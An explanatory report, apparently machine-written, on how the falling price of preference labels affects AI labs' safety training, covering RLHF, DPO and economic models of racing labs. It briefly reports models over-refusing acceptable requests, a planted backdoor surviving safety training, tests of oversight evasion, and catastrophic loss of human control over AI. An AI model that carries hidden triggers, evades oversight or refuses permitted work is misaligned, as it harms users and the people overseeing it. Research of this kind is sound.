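# How the falling cost of preference data changes AI labs' incentives for safety training

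## What preference data is and how it enters safety training

Preference data records which answer a judge prefers when a language model gives two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers collect these records in bulk for post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, stay honest and keep within its instructions. The judges were originally people, often crowdworkers. Since 2022, developers have given much of the judging to other models, which cost a small fraction of what people do.

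A developer that pays less for each preference judgment could buy more safety training with the same money, or keep its safety training unchanged and spend the savings elsewhere. How freely it can choose depends on what the judgments do in training and on the other costs of safety training.

### From one comparison to a trained model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer recommends a fictitious app for doing this. The other declines, on the grounds that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be illegal. A judge who reads both and prefers the refusal has produced one comparison, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers.

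Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, points out that judging an answer is much easier than writing one, for both people and models. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the answer was judged better than the one it was compared with. For example, a curt refusal of the wifi request is chosen over the hacking advice, but might be rejected in favour of a refusal that gives reasons.

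Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such records into a score and then trains the model to raise its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three phases. The developer fine-tunes the model on good example answers. It then samples pairs of answers from that model, collects judgments on them, and trains a reward model: a second network that assigns a single number to any answer. The usual link between these numbers and the judgments is the Bradley-Terry model. Write x for the wifi prompt, A for the refusal, B for the hacking advice and r for the score. Then

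P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores imply an even chance that a judge prefers the refusal, and a lead of two points implies 88 per cent. The developer fits the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), averaged over all pairs. For the wifi pair this penalty is 0.13 when the refusal leads by two points, 0.69 at a tie and 2.13 when the hacking advice leads by two, so wrongly ordered pairs pull hardest on the reward model.

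Reinforcement learning is the last phase. The model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts x and answers y, is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability before this phase began, and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Without that penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. The penalty doesn't guarantee good answers. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long became overly harsh towards harmful requests, or padded their answers with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

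Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Their algebra shows that the best model under the formula above implies a reward for each answer: β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both wifi answers share the prompt, so that term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. The developer can therefore train the model on the pairs directly, by minimising

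−log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

Each training step makes the refusal more likely and the hacking advice less likely, and the adjustment is stronger when the implied rewards rank the pair wrongly. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the advice. The implied chance that a judge prefers the refusal has then risen only from 50 to about 53 per cent, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. DPO takes less computing and engineering effort than RLHF but needs the same kind of comparisons.

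Lambert reports that preference comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, although the public evidence for this is thin. If that is right, labels become less useful as models change, and labs need to buy new ones for each generation. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the qualities a reward model compresses into a single score. Because safety labels and helpfulness labels both shape that score, buying more of one kind can change what the other achieves.

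### A model takes over the judging

AI feedback, also known as RLAIF, keeps the same process but replaces the human judge with an AI model. It originated with Constitutional AI, for which Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and used them in two stages. In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers using a principle and rewrote them. The team then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The wifi refusal is one of their sample rewrites.

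The second stage produced preference data. A feedback model received a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. Under one such principle, the model had to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The team used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two letters as the label, so the wifi comparison might enter training as 0.9 against 0.1 instead of as a choice of one answer. This yielded 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with no human harm labels. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

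Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the human labels came from an earlier period in which workers had rewarded evasive answers, while the workers who judged the final models had instructions to mark such answers down. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) later found AI and human feedback about equally effective for summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

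Bai and colleagues were drawn to AI feedback partly by its price, but they also wanted to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* says AI feedback has since become a default method, and puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested how much model quality each kind of data buys for the same budget.

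People still supply some preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent and more biased. This difference is a problem for safety because a feedback model with a blind spot will mislabel every comparison of that type, while a careless worker mislabels only an occasional one.

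### Why written safety rules suited AI judges

An AI can judge answers more easily when someone can write down what a good answer contains, as with refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, explains that human safety labels are slow and costly to collect and go out of date when the policy changes. Annotators also fall back on their own habits when their instructions have gaps. For example, some favoured answers to self-harm messages that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere.

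The team broke its policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, refuses clearly or uses judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true. Reinforcement learning used a weighted sum of these estimates directly as reward, added to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. Under OpenAI's example policy, the best reply to a request for criminal advice is a brief apology and a statement of inability to help. A refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and compliance ranks last. This policy would probably penalise Anthropic's model refusal of the wifi request, which criticises the idea and advises strongly against it. Two developers who both care about safety can therefore label the same pair of answers differently because their written policies differ.

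In a blind evaluation by researchers on the team, the model trained on human safety labels produced no disallowed content but wrongly refused about 15 per cent of acceptable requests. The model trained with rules wrongly refused 3 per cent, and about 3 per cent of its answers fell short on safety. The sample was small, with only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal. In this experiment, switching from human labels to AI grading made the model much more useful but slightly less safe, so even the benefits of a better safety method can come partly in the form of a more helpful product.

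Mu and colleagues expected more difficulty with subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, where explicit rules are hard to write. Parts of safety are subjective too. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, replaced a list of standalone principles with explained reasons because rigid rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, though it kept a few absolute prohibitions. Claude uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses.

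### What safety training needs besides labels

The OpenAI experiment also shows what inputs this kind of training needs. Before grading could start, someone had to decide on a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which sets the right kind of response to each. Mu and colleagues took those decisions as given. They then needed about 6,700 safety-related conversations, including harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. For example, the wifi prompt could be paired with a question about resetting one's own router. Without such harmless requests, a model can score perfectly on safety by refusing everything.

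Researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions over several rounds. The grader also had to be a strong model. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest 44 per cent. The grader, the reward model and the reinforcement learning runs all needed computing power, while fitting the weights on the rules took a couple of minutes and could run on a laptop.

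Evaluation reveals mistakes in preference data, but often late. The first model that the team trained on human safety data refused every acceptable request in the test set. The safety data made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, but too few of its comparisons for acceptable requests ranked a refusal as the worse response. More labels with the same imbalance would not have fixed the problem, which the team discovered only after a full reinforcement learning run. The team then repaired the data by hand and trained again.

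Human labelling adds to the time safety training takes. Lambert says that a typical small contract with an annotation vendor, a company that recruits people to label data, costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and that buyers throw away much of the early data. The buyer must have its training and evaluation tools ready beforehand. A release also requires tests that have little to do with preference labels. Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 5 covered weapons knowledge, hacking, child safety and attempts to evade oversight, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests.

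Preference labels may not be the main source of a model's safety. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that most safety-relevant properties in its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team did not extend the finding to other developers' models. Where it holds, cheaper preference labels affect a fairly small part of what makes the model safe.

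### Where the saving can go

The question for this report is whether a developer does more safety training when the price of a preference label falls and nothing else changes. The developer might spend the savings on safety training, either on more labels or on the testers and policy writers that labels cannot replace. It might instead train the model to write better code, release it a few weeks earlier, charge customers less, or keep the money as profit. It may well do several of these at once.

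"More safety training" can mean a larger quantity of labels, more spending on them, or a larger share of the whole training budget going to safety. Spending is the number of labels multiplied by the price of each. For example, a hypothetical developer might have a training budget of $10 million and see its price per label fall from $5 to 5 cents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a safety label (dollars) | 5.00 | 0.05 |
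| Quantity of safety labels | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Spending on safety labels (dollars) | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Policies, prompts, experts, compute and evaluation for safety (dollars) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Safety's share of the training budget | 15% | 10.5% |

The developer buys ten times as many safety labels, spends a tenth as much on them, and moves the 450,000 dollars it saves to capability training. It could truthfully announce a tenfold increase in safety data even though safety's share of the budget had fallen by almost a third. Spending on labels fell because the quantity bought grew by a smaller factor than the price fell, a response that economists measure as price elasticity. The table also shows that a hundredfold fall in the label price cut the total cost of safety training by only 30 per cent, because labels are only part of that cost.

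None of these figures measures how safe the model is. The extra 900,000 comparisons might cover new kinds of harmful request or repeat the wifi example in other words. Mu and colleagues found that about 300 prompts per category were enough to fit their rule weights, so adding more data can stop helping early in at least some parts of the process.

Cheaper preference data could narrow or widen the safety gap, which is the difference in measured safety behaviour between developers' models. Lambert notes that cheap AI feedback opened RLHF experiments to people who could not previously afford them. The gap would narrow if a small developer that used to buy no safety labels started buying them, while a large one that already had plenty put its savings into capability. It would widen if the large developer instead spent the savings on experts and evaluation that its rival could not afford.

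## Economic models of one lab facing cheaper data

The hypothetical developer in the last table bought ten times as many safety labels after a hundredfold price cut, but the example didn't explain why it chose ten times rather than two or a hundred. Economic models explain the choice by assuming that accidents cost the lab money. The cost of an accident, such as a chatbot insulting a customer or giving bad legal advice, includes fines and lost business.

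### How many labels a cost-minimising lab buys

Write n for the number of safety labels, κ for the cost of each, Q for how much people use the model, and b for the accident cost per unit of use when the lab has a single label. If β is the rate at which data reduces accidents, accidents and data together cost the lab

bQ/n^β + κn

With β at 0.5, each doubling of the data cuts accident costs by 29 per cent. One more label costs κ and saves about βbQ/n^(1+β), a saving that shrinks as labels accumulate. The lab stops buying when the saving has shrunk to κ, which gives

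n* = (βbQ/κ)^(1/(1+β))

Spending on labels, κn*, is therefore proportional to κ^(β/(1+β)). When κ falls, the lab buys more labels but spends less on them. The price elasticity is 1/(1+β), which is below one for any positive β. This simplifies a model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) that also includes client firms and bargaining.

Suppose a lab buys 100,000 labels at $1.30 each, and the price then falls to $0.01. Banerjee and colleagues used roughly these prices for a human and a synthetic comparison. If β is 0.5 and the lab was already minimising its costs, accidents must have been costing it $260,000. The table compares three ways the lab could respond to the lower price.

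| | Labels | Data cost ($) | Accident cost ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, at $1.30 | 100,000 | 130,000 | 260,000 | 390,000 |
| Fixed safety target, at $0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 260,000 | 261,000 |
| Cost minimisation, at $0.01 | 2.6 million | 26,000 | 51,000 | 77,000 |
| Fixed budget, at $0.01 | 13 million | 130,000 | 23,000 | 153,000 |

A lab with a fixed safety target frees $129,000. It might have such a target if a regulator or a large customer demanded a certain standard and the lab had no interest in exceeding it. A lab with a fixed budget, perhaps because it has pledged to spend a set sum on safety, buys 13 million labels. A cost-minimising lab falls between the two. It buys 2.6 million labels and stops there because any more would cost more than the accidents they prevent. Going up to 13 million would cost another $104,000 and prevent only about $28,000 of accidents.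 The lab keeps the money left over as profit or spends it on another project.

Spending on labels would return to $130,000 if usage rose about elevenfold, because accident costs are proportional to usage. A lab whose product is spreading quickly could therefore spend more on safety data every year even as the price falls, and its rising spending would not be evidence of how it responds to the price.

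The result also depends on the other costs of each label. If training on a label and checking it add $0.10, the full cost per label falls from $1.40 to $0.11, and the cost-minimising quantity rises only about 5.5-fold, to 545,000. Even free labels would raise it only 5.8-fold. Costs that don't vary with the number of labels, such as the cost of writing a policy, don't affect the quantity once the lab has decided to do safety training. They affect whether a small developer starts at all, and cheaper labels could lead one to start.

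### Whether more labels keep helping

The formula assumes that each doubling of the data cuts accidents by the same proportion, which experiments give reason to doubt. The models that Banerjee and colleagues trained on synthetic helpfulness data stopped improving well before the budget reached $1,000, enough for about 98,000 comparisons. At that budget, one model's win rate against reference answers had fallen from 0.876 to 0.794. The models were small, their data came from a single small generator, and the experiments tested helpfulness, not safety. But if safety data has a similar ceiling, a lab that already owns 100,000 labels gains little from buying more, and cost minimisation gives much the same result as the fixed target.

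Studies of safety fine-tuning suggest the same, although they mostly use examples of safe answers instead of preference pairs. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), additional safety examples brought smaller and smaller safety gains while the model refused more harmless requests. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics problems. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples made attacks much less successful, but raising the proportion further sometimes made them more successful. Possibly the examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to them.

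Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful, because a developer can mix in enough ordinary data to preserve the balance. But if extra refusals annoy customers, each label carries a further cost. Economists would call this part of the safety tax, the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Like the $0.10 for training and checking, this cost remains when the label price falls, so it limits how many more labels the lab buys.

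The quality of the data can matter more than its quantity. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safe answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. A strong automated attack succeeded against 66 per cent of harmful test questions before training and 54 per cent afterwards. They found that many of the training answers wavered over whether to play along with the attacker's framing before refusing. They then obtained another 1,000 answers with a prompt that told DeepSeek-R1 to refuse without considering alternatives. Training on these instead reduced the attack's success rate to 12 per cent. Most of the gain came from working out what was wrong with the first set, and cheap labels do little to reduce the cost of that work.

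Meeting a fixed safety target may take more effort as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. The computing needed to hold attack success below 10 per cent grew with model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. If labels followed the same rule, the lab in the table would need 400,000 of them for such a model. They would cost $4,000, so the 130-fold price cut would still free $126,000. However, the exponent comes from small text classifiers. Canale also found that a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, survived safety training at four of five model sizes when the trainers did not know the trigger, so buying more of the same labels might not meet every safety target, however low the price.

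### A provider that sells to competing firms

A lab that sells access to its model often doesn't directly bear the losses from accidents. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a provider's model as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first chooses how many labels to train on. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to collect its own safety data, and chooses how much to sell.

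An agency's own data fits its business better than the provider's. In the model, n labels from the provider are equivalent to n^ρ of the agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 provider labels are equivalent to 100 agency labels. Each agency solves the same problem as the single lab above, except that the formula replaces usage with the profit the agency loses when its costs per sale rise. This loss includes sales that rivals would take. With two agencies selling close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), the term is 25 per cent larger than the agency's sales alone. Competing agencies therefore tend to buy more safety data than would maximise their joint profit, although competition also shrinks the profits that motivate them to buy it.

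The provider gains from safety only through fees. A safer model reduces each agency's accident costs or the amount of data it has to collect, and the provider bargains for a share of that benefit. The table below applies Tsoy's formulas to invented numbers, with ρ and β both at 0.5. It assumes that the provider's labels get cheaper while the price of the agencies' own data stays the same.

| Provider's price per label (start = 100) | Provider's labels | Worth in agency labels | Each agency's own labels | Total per agency | Provider's spending (start = 100) |
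|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 6,300,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 630 |

As the price of safety data falls to a tenth of its initial level, the provider's spending on it rises tenfold, but the chatbots become no safer because the provider is only replacing data that the agencies used to collect. The price elasticity of its demand in this range is 1/(1−ρ), or 2 here, because each agency label it replaces saves the same amount. Once the agencies collect nothing, further labels are worth their price only if they prevent enough accidents. The elasticity drops to 1/(1+ρβ), or 0.8, and spending falls with the price while safety improves. A provider's data budget is therefore a misleading measure of its safety effort in both stages.

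The agencies can use AI labelling too. If their costs fall at the same rate as the provider's, the provider has no reason to change how much data it buys as long as the agencies still collect data. Its spending then falls in proportion to the price, and the agencies buy the extra labels. The provider pays for its data before it negotiates, so it keeps as profit whatever it saves on labels it would have bought anyway. The agencies share their savings with the provider through the fee. Money saved on safety doesn't affect capability research in this model, because the provider has no capability budget.

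### Why the provider may do too little, and what standards change

The provider pays the whole cost of its safety data but receives only part of the benefit. If it charges subscriptions and captures half of what each agency gains, with ρ at 0.5 and the agencies still collecting data, it buys a quarter of the labels that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would be better off paying it to do more, but each one negotiates alone and would rather the others paid. That share stays at a quarter at any label price, so cheaper data leads the provider to buy more labels without bringing it proportionally closer to the industry's optimum. A subsidy to the provider could close the gap. In the model, a provider with strong bargaining power can also buy more than the industry's optimum once the agencies have stopped collecting data.

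A minimum standard for the finished chatbots has no effect if the agencies already exceed it. A higher standard makes the agencies collect more data, and the provider never responds by doing less. While the agencies still collect data, a modest standard for the provider's model only shifts work from them to the provider, and the chatbots get safer only if the standard exceeds what the agencies would have reached themselves. Very strict standards of either kind can lead agencies to abandon the model or the provider to leave the market.

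A fixed safety standard also has less effect as data gets cheaper. In the single-lab example, suppose a rule requires the level of safety that 500,000 labels provide. At $1.30 per label, the rule would make the lab use five times as many labels as it would choose on its own. At $0.01, it would have no effect, because the lab would choose 2.6 million anyway. While the rule binds, further price cuts save the lab money but don't increase safety. A regulator who wanted cheaper data to lead to more safety would have to raise the standard as the price fell.

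*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) is less favourable to standards. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it. Suppose that without regulation the developer would raise safety to 1 and the specialist would then raise it to 2. A rule that requires only the specialist to reach 1.6 can lower the final level from 2 to 1.6, because the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to comply. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost curves and lack of competing clients. I don't expect either model to be a good guide to a particular law, but both imply that a developer's safety effort depends on who else will do the work.

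Tsoy restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors whose frequency falls smoothly with more data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. This omission matters because a lab can't lose more than it has, while a catastrophe could do far more damage than that, mostly to people who are neither its customers nor its owners. A lab that minimised its own costs would therefore buy too little protection against catastrophes at any label price.

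### When safety competes for computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does model catastrophe, in the form of a permanent loss of human control over AI. The lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, starting at 50, 5 and 45 per cent. More for safety has to mean less for one of the others. The model covers an 18-month period of rapid progress, and safety research builds up knowledge S that multiplies the danger by e^(−S). With a safety share of s, the knowledge grows each month by

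σ[½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

where σ is the productivity of safety research. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing, and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

In the main scenario, the starting shares give a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also runs the model at 25 per cent. Both figures are assumptions rather than estimates. A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the probability of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how far capability slips. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their service, safety's share can rise to 14.8 per cent, and the probability falls to 58 per cent. Concentrating the safety work early in the period lowers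 it to 51 per cent.

Each unit of computing taken from capability research rather than from customers reduces the danger 25 per cent more, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. Taking computing from capability research also delays the finished system and the service customers would get from it. Taking it from customers sacrifices less only if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of the lab's computing once capability research ends. This threshold varies considerably with the assumptions, such as how quickly extra service loses its value to customers.

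The model contains no prices, so the closest equivalent to cheaper data is a higher σ. Gan tests a case in which safety research is 50 per cent more productive. With the shares held at their starting values, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, and the entire gain goes to safety. By the same formula, a lab that accepted the original 75 per cent could cut its safety share from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent and give the difference to customers. The model excludes this choice because it sets 5 per cent as the minimum for safety and a regulator makes the decision. It shows how large the cut could be but doesn't predict whether a lab would make it. Preference labels are only one input to safety research, so even a very large fall in their price would probably raise σ by much less than 50 per cent.

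Customers could use some of the freed computing power. Gan cites estimates of just above one for the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output, so a 1 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 per cent. In the single-lab formula, more use leads to more accidents, which gives the lab a reason to buy more safety labels. Part of the saving would then go back into safety.

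Anthropic has said in a securities filing that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply and that it puts frontier research first. Gan infers that the company values computing used for research above the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, a lab like Anthropic that saved on safety training would be more likely to put the savings into capability research than into cheaper or more plentiful service. Part of the value of that research is in staying ahead of rivals, which Gan represents only by a 12-month limit on delay.

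## Economic models of competing labs

Competition affects how much a lab invests in safety because resources used for safety can't be used to get ahead of rivals. Economists usually model this pressure as a race for a prize, in which hurrying makes a shared disaster more likely. Several of the models below include the price of an input that all labs buy, or the productivity of safety work. None includes preference data, but a fall in its cost could plausibly act like a change in either of these.

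### A race with one shared input

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study labs that buy computing power at a price r per unit and divide it between performance and safety. Write x for the amount a lab puts into performance and z for the amount it puts into safety. The lab then achieves

p = B x^β

s = A z^α / p^θ

where p is its performance and s its safety. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β set how fast their returns diminish. At 0.5, a lab has to quadruple an input to double the result. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its safety unless the lab does more safety work. If θ is zero, performance doesn't affect safety at all.

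Safety, s, is the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster. When s is 3, the odds are three to one, which is a 75 per cent chance. In the basic version, each lab can cause a disaster independently, so two labs at 75 per cent have a 56 per cent chance of both avoiding one.

A lab's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. With twice its only rival's performance, it wins two times out of three. The prize is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing. After a disaster nobody collects the prize, and each lab pays a cost d. If σ is the chance that no lab causes a disaster, a lab's expected payoff is

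σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + z)

Putting more into performance raises q. When θ is positive, it also lowers σ, which hurts both labs equally, but the lab ignores its rival's losses. Both labs choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither lab can do better by changing only its own. Jensen and colleagues found these equilibria by computer, letting each simulated lab respond to the other's last plan until neither changed. They therefore present their claims as robust observations, patterns that held at every combination of values they tested, rather than as theorems.

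Claim 1 concerns identical labs that pay the same price. A cheaper input makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. The reason lies in how safety responds when a lab scales up everything at once. Multiplying both x and z by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Suppose a lab quadruples both inputs:

- If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety change by a factor of 4^(−0.25), or 0.71. A lab that started at 75 per cent drops to 68 per cent.
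- If θ is 0.5, the factor is 4^0.25, or 1.41, and the same lab rises to 81 per cent.

A lab that doubles its performance work has to multiply its safety work by 2^(θβ/α) to keep the same odds. When α = β, this multiple is 2.8 if θ is 1.5 and 1.4 if θ is 0.5. A cheaper input therefore reduces safety only if safety work has to grow faster than performance work to keep those odds.

There is little evidence on which side of that line real systems fall. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, which suggests that α and β are close but doesn't give a value for θ. Canale's exponent of 0.60 for adversarial training would put θβ/α at 0.6 or less if performance work grows at least in proportion to model size. That is on the favourable side, if results from small text classifiers also apply to real systems.

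### Cheap data for everything, or for safety alone

If AI feedback makes comparisons about helpfulness and about harm equally cheap, the effect resembles a fall in r. A grader that checks answers against a written refusal policy is useful mainly for safety, so improving it resembles a rise in A, because the same money buys more safety. With α at 0.5, doubling A has the same effect as cutting the price of safety-only inputs to a quarter.

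Jensen and colleagues analyse a change in the shared price, and consider different values of A only where labs disagree about it. The table below applies their formulas to both kinds of price cut, using invented values. It assumes that two identical labs compete, α and β are both 0.5, a disaster does each lab damage equal to half the value of the prize, and the starting chance of a disaster is 19 per cent.

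| θ | Inputs that fall to a quarter of their price | Safety inputs (start = 1) | Performance inputs (start = 1) | Safety's share of spending | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None (start) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 1.5 | All | 4.4 | 3.2 | 58% | 21% |
| 1.5 | Safety only | 3.2 | 1.4 | 36% | 15% |
| 0.5 | None (start) | 1 | 1 | 33% | 19% |
| 0.5 | All | 3.4 | 4.4 | 28% | 15% |
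| 0.5 | Safety only | 2.8 | 1.2 | 23% | 13% |

When θ is 1.5 and everything gets cheaper, the labs respond to the growing danger by spending a larger share of their money on safety, but a disaster still becomes slightly more likely. In the other three cases, the share spent on safety falls while the labs become safer. Anyone who used that share to judge whether these labs were becoming safer would be wrong in all four cases.

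In this example, the safety-only price cuts always reduce the chance of a disaster. That chance would fall to 10 per cent if the labs did not change their spending, but they spend less on safety and more on performance. This offsets about half of the possible reduction when θ is 1.5 and about a quarter when θ is 0.5.

How much of this carries over to preference data is partly a matter of judgment. The scaling rule follows algebraically for any input that both capability and safety work use, as long as each result grows as a power of the amount used. Applying the rule to labels assumes that they meet this condition, and the early plateau in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness experiments is evidence against that. Computing also probably makes up a larger share of the cost of capability training than of safety training, so a fall in the label price would reduce the cost of capability training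 by a smaller proportion. Cheaper labels would therefore act partly like a safety-only discount, even if they served both purposes.

### When only one lab gets the discount

Labs may pay different prices for preference data. A lab with a strong model can use it as a judge, while a rival might have to rent one or rely on a weaker model. Jensen and colleagues tested what happens when a single lab gets its input more cheaply. With a large enough discount, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent, because the other labs can barely compete and the favoured lab can focus on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A lab that valued faster progress for its own sake would keep pushing for performance even after its rivals had fallen behind.

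Unless θ is too low, cutting one lab's price initially makes a disaster more likely, for the same reason as in Claim 1, so smaller discounts can do harm. The effect also depends on which lab gets the discount. Suppose one lab is better at turning inputs into performance and each lab can cause a disaster independently. When θ is low, a half-price discount for the stronger lab widens its lead and pushes the weaker lab to cut corners, so giving the discount to the weaker lab does more good. When θ is moderately high, a wider lead takes pressure off the stronger lab, so it is better to give the discount to that lab. When θ is very high, it is better to give neither lab a discount.

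A discount for the more cautious lab can also do less for safety than expected. In many of the cases tested where one lab expected a disaster to harm it more, helping its less cautious rival led to greater safety. When the less cautious lab falls behind, it gives up a lot of safety to catch up, and the cautious lab may not be able to offset that loss.

### Risk compensation

Labs in the table offset part of each safety-only gain by moving money into performance. This is a form of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because protection has become better or cheaper. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when risk compensation is large enough to leave everyone in more danger than before.

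A preliminary paper models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge rises at random through three levels, and at the third it can deploy safely. Before then, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it wins, and −e if it loses, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

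In one example e is 0.3, and one state starts ahead of the other. How they behave depends on the chance that deploying the most powerful available version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20 per cent, both states can hold off, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but the two states deploy the powerful version if they become tied.
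- Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Research that lowered this risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous, because two states that had been holding back would start deploying at full power. Once they are both doing so, every further safety improvement reduces the overall risk. Safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is higher, because states that dread losing deploy their most powerful versions even when the danger is great. Stafford and colleagues prove the reversal for tied rivals over part of the range of possible values, and they show it computationally for an unequal race. Throughout, they assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

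Something similar could happen between companies. Suppose two labs each have an agent that runs commands on a customer's computer, but hold it back because it follows malicious instructions too often. Cheap safety data then makes such failures much rarer, and both labs release the agent to millions of people. Total harm could rise even though each session is safer. If both labs had already released the agent, the same data would have reduced the harm. Commercial rivals may be closer to the low-enmity example than hostile states are, since a lab that loses one product race can usually sell the next product. That would make reversals more of a concern, but only for systems that labs are holding back.

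A related model, in which every company receives a safety advance, is the closest match to cheap safety-only data. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how competing companies can respond by building systems so much more powerful that the whole benefit is lost. This can't happen when companies are already at a performance boundary, where pushing further is prohibitively expensive, so any safety improvement there reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at that boundary, so their systems may benefit most reliably from cheap safety data.

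Modeling Cooperation also doubts that a reversal would occur in practice. In its model, a reversal happens only if the safety advance works at every level of performance and the contest follows one particular formula. Most risk compensation, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, reduces the safety gain without eliminating it.

### Why faster safety progress need not end a race

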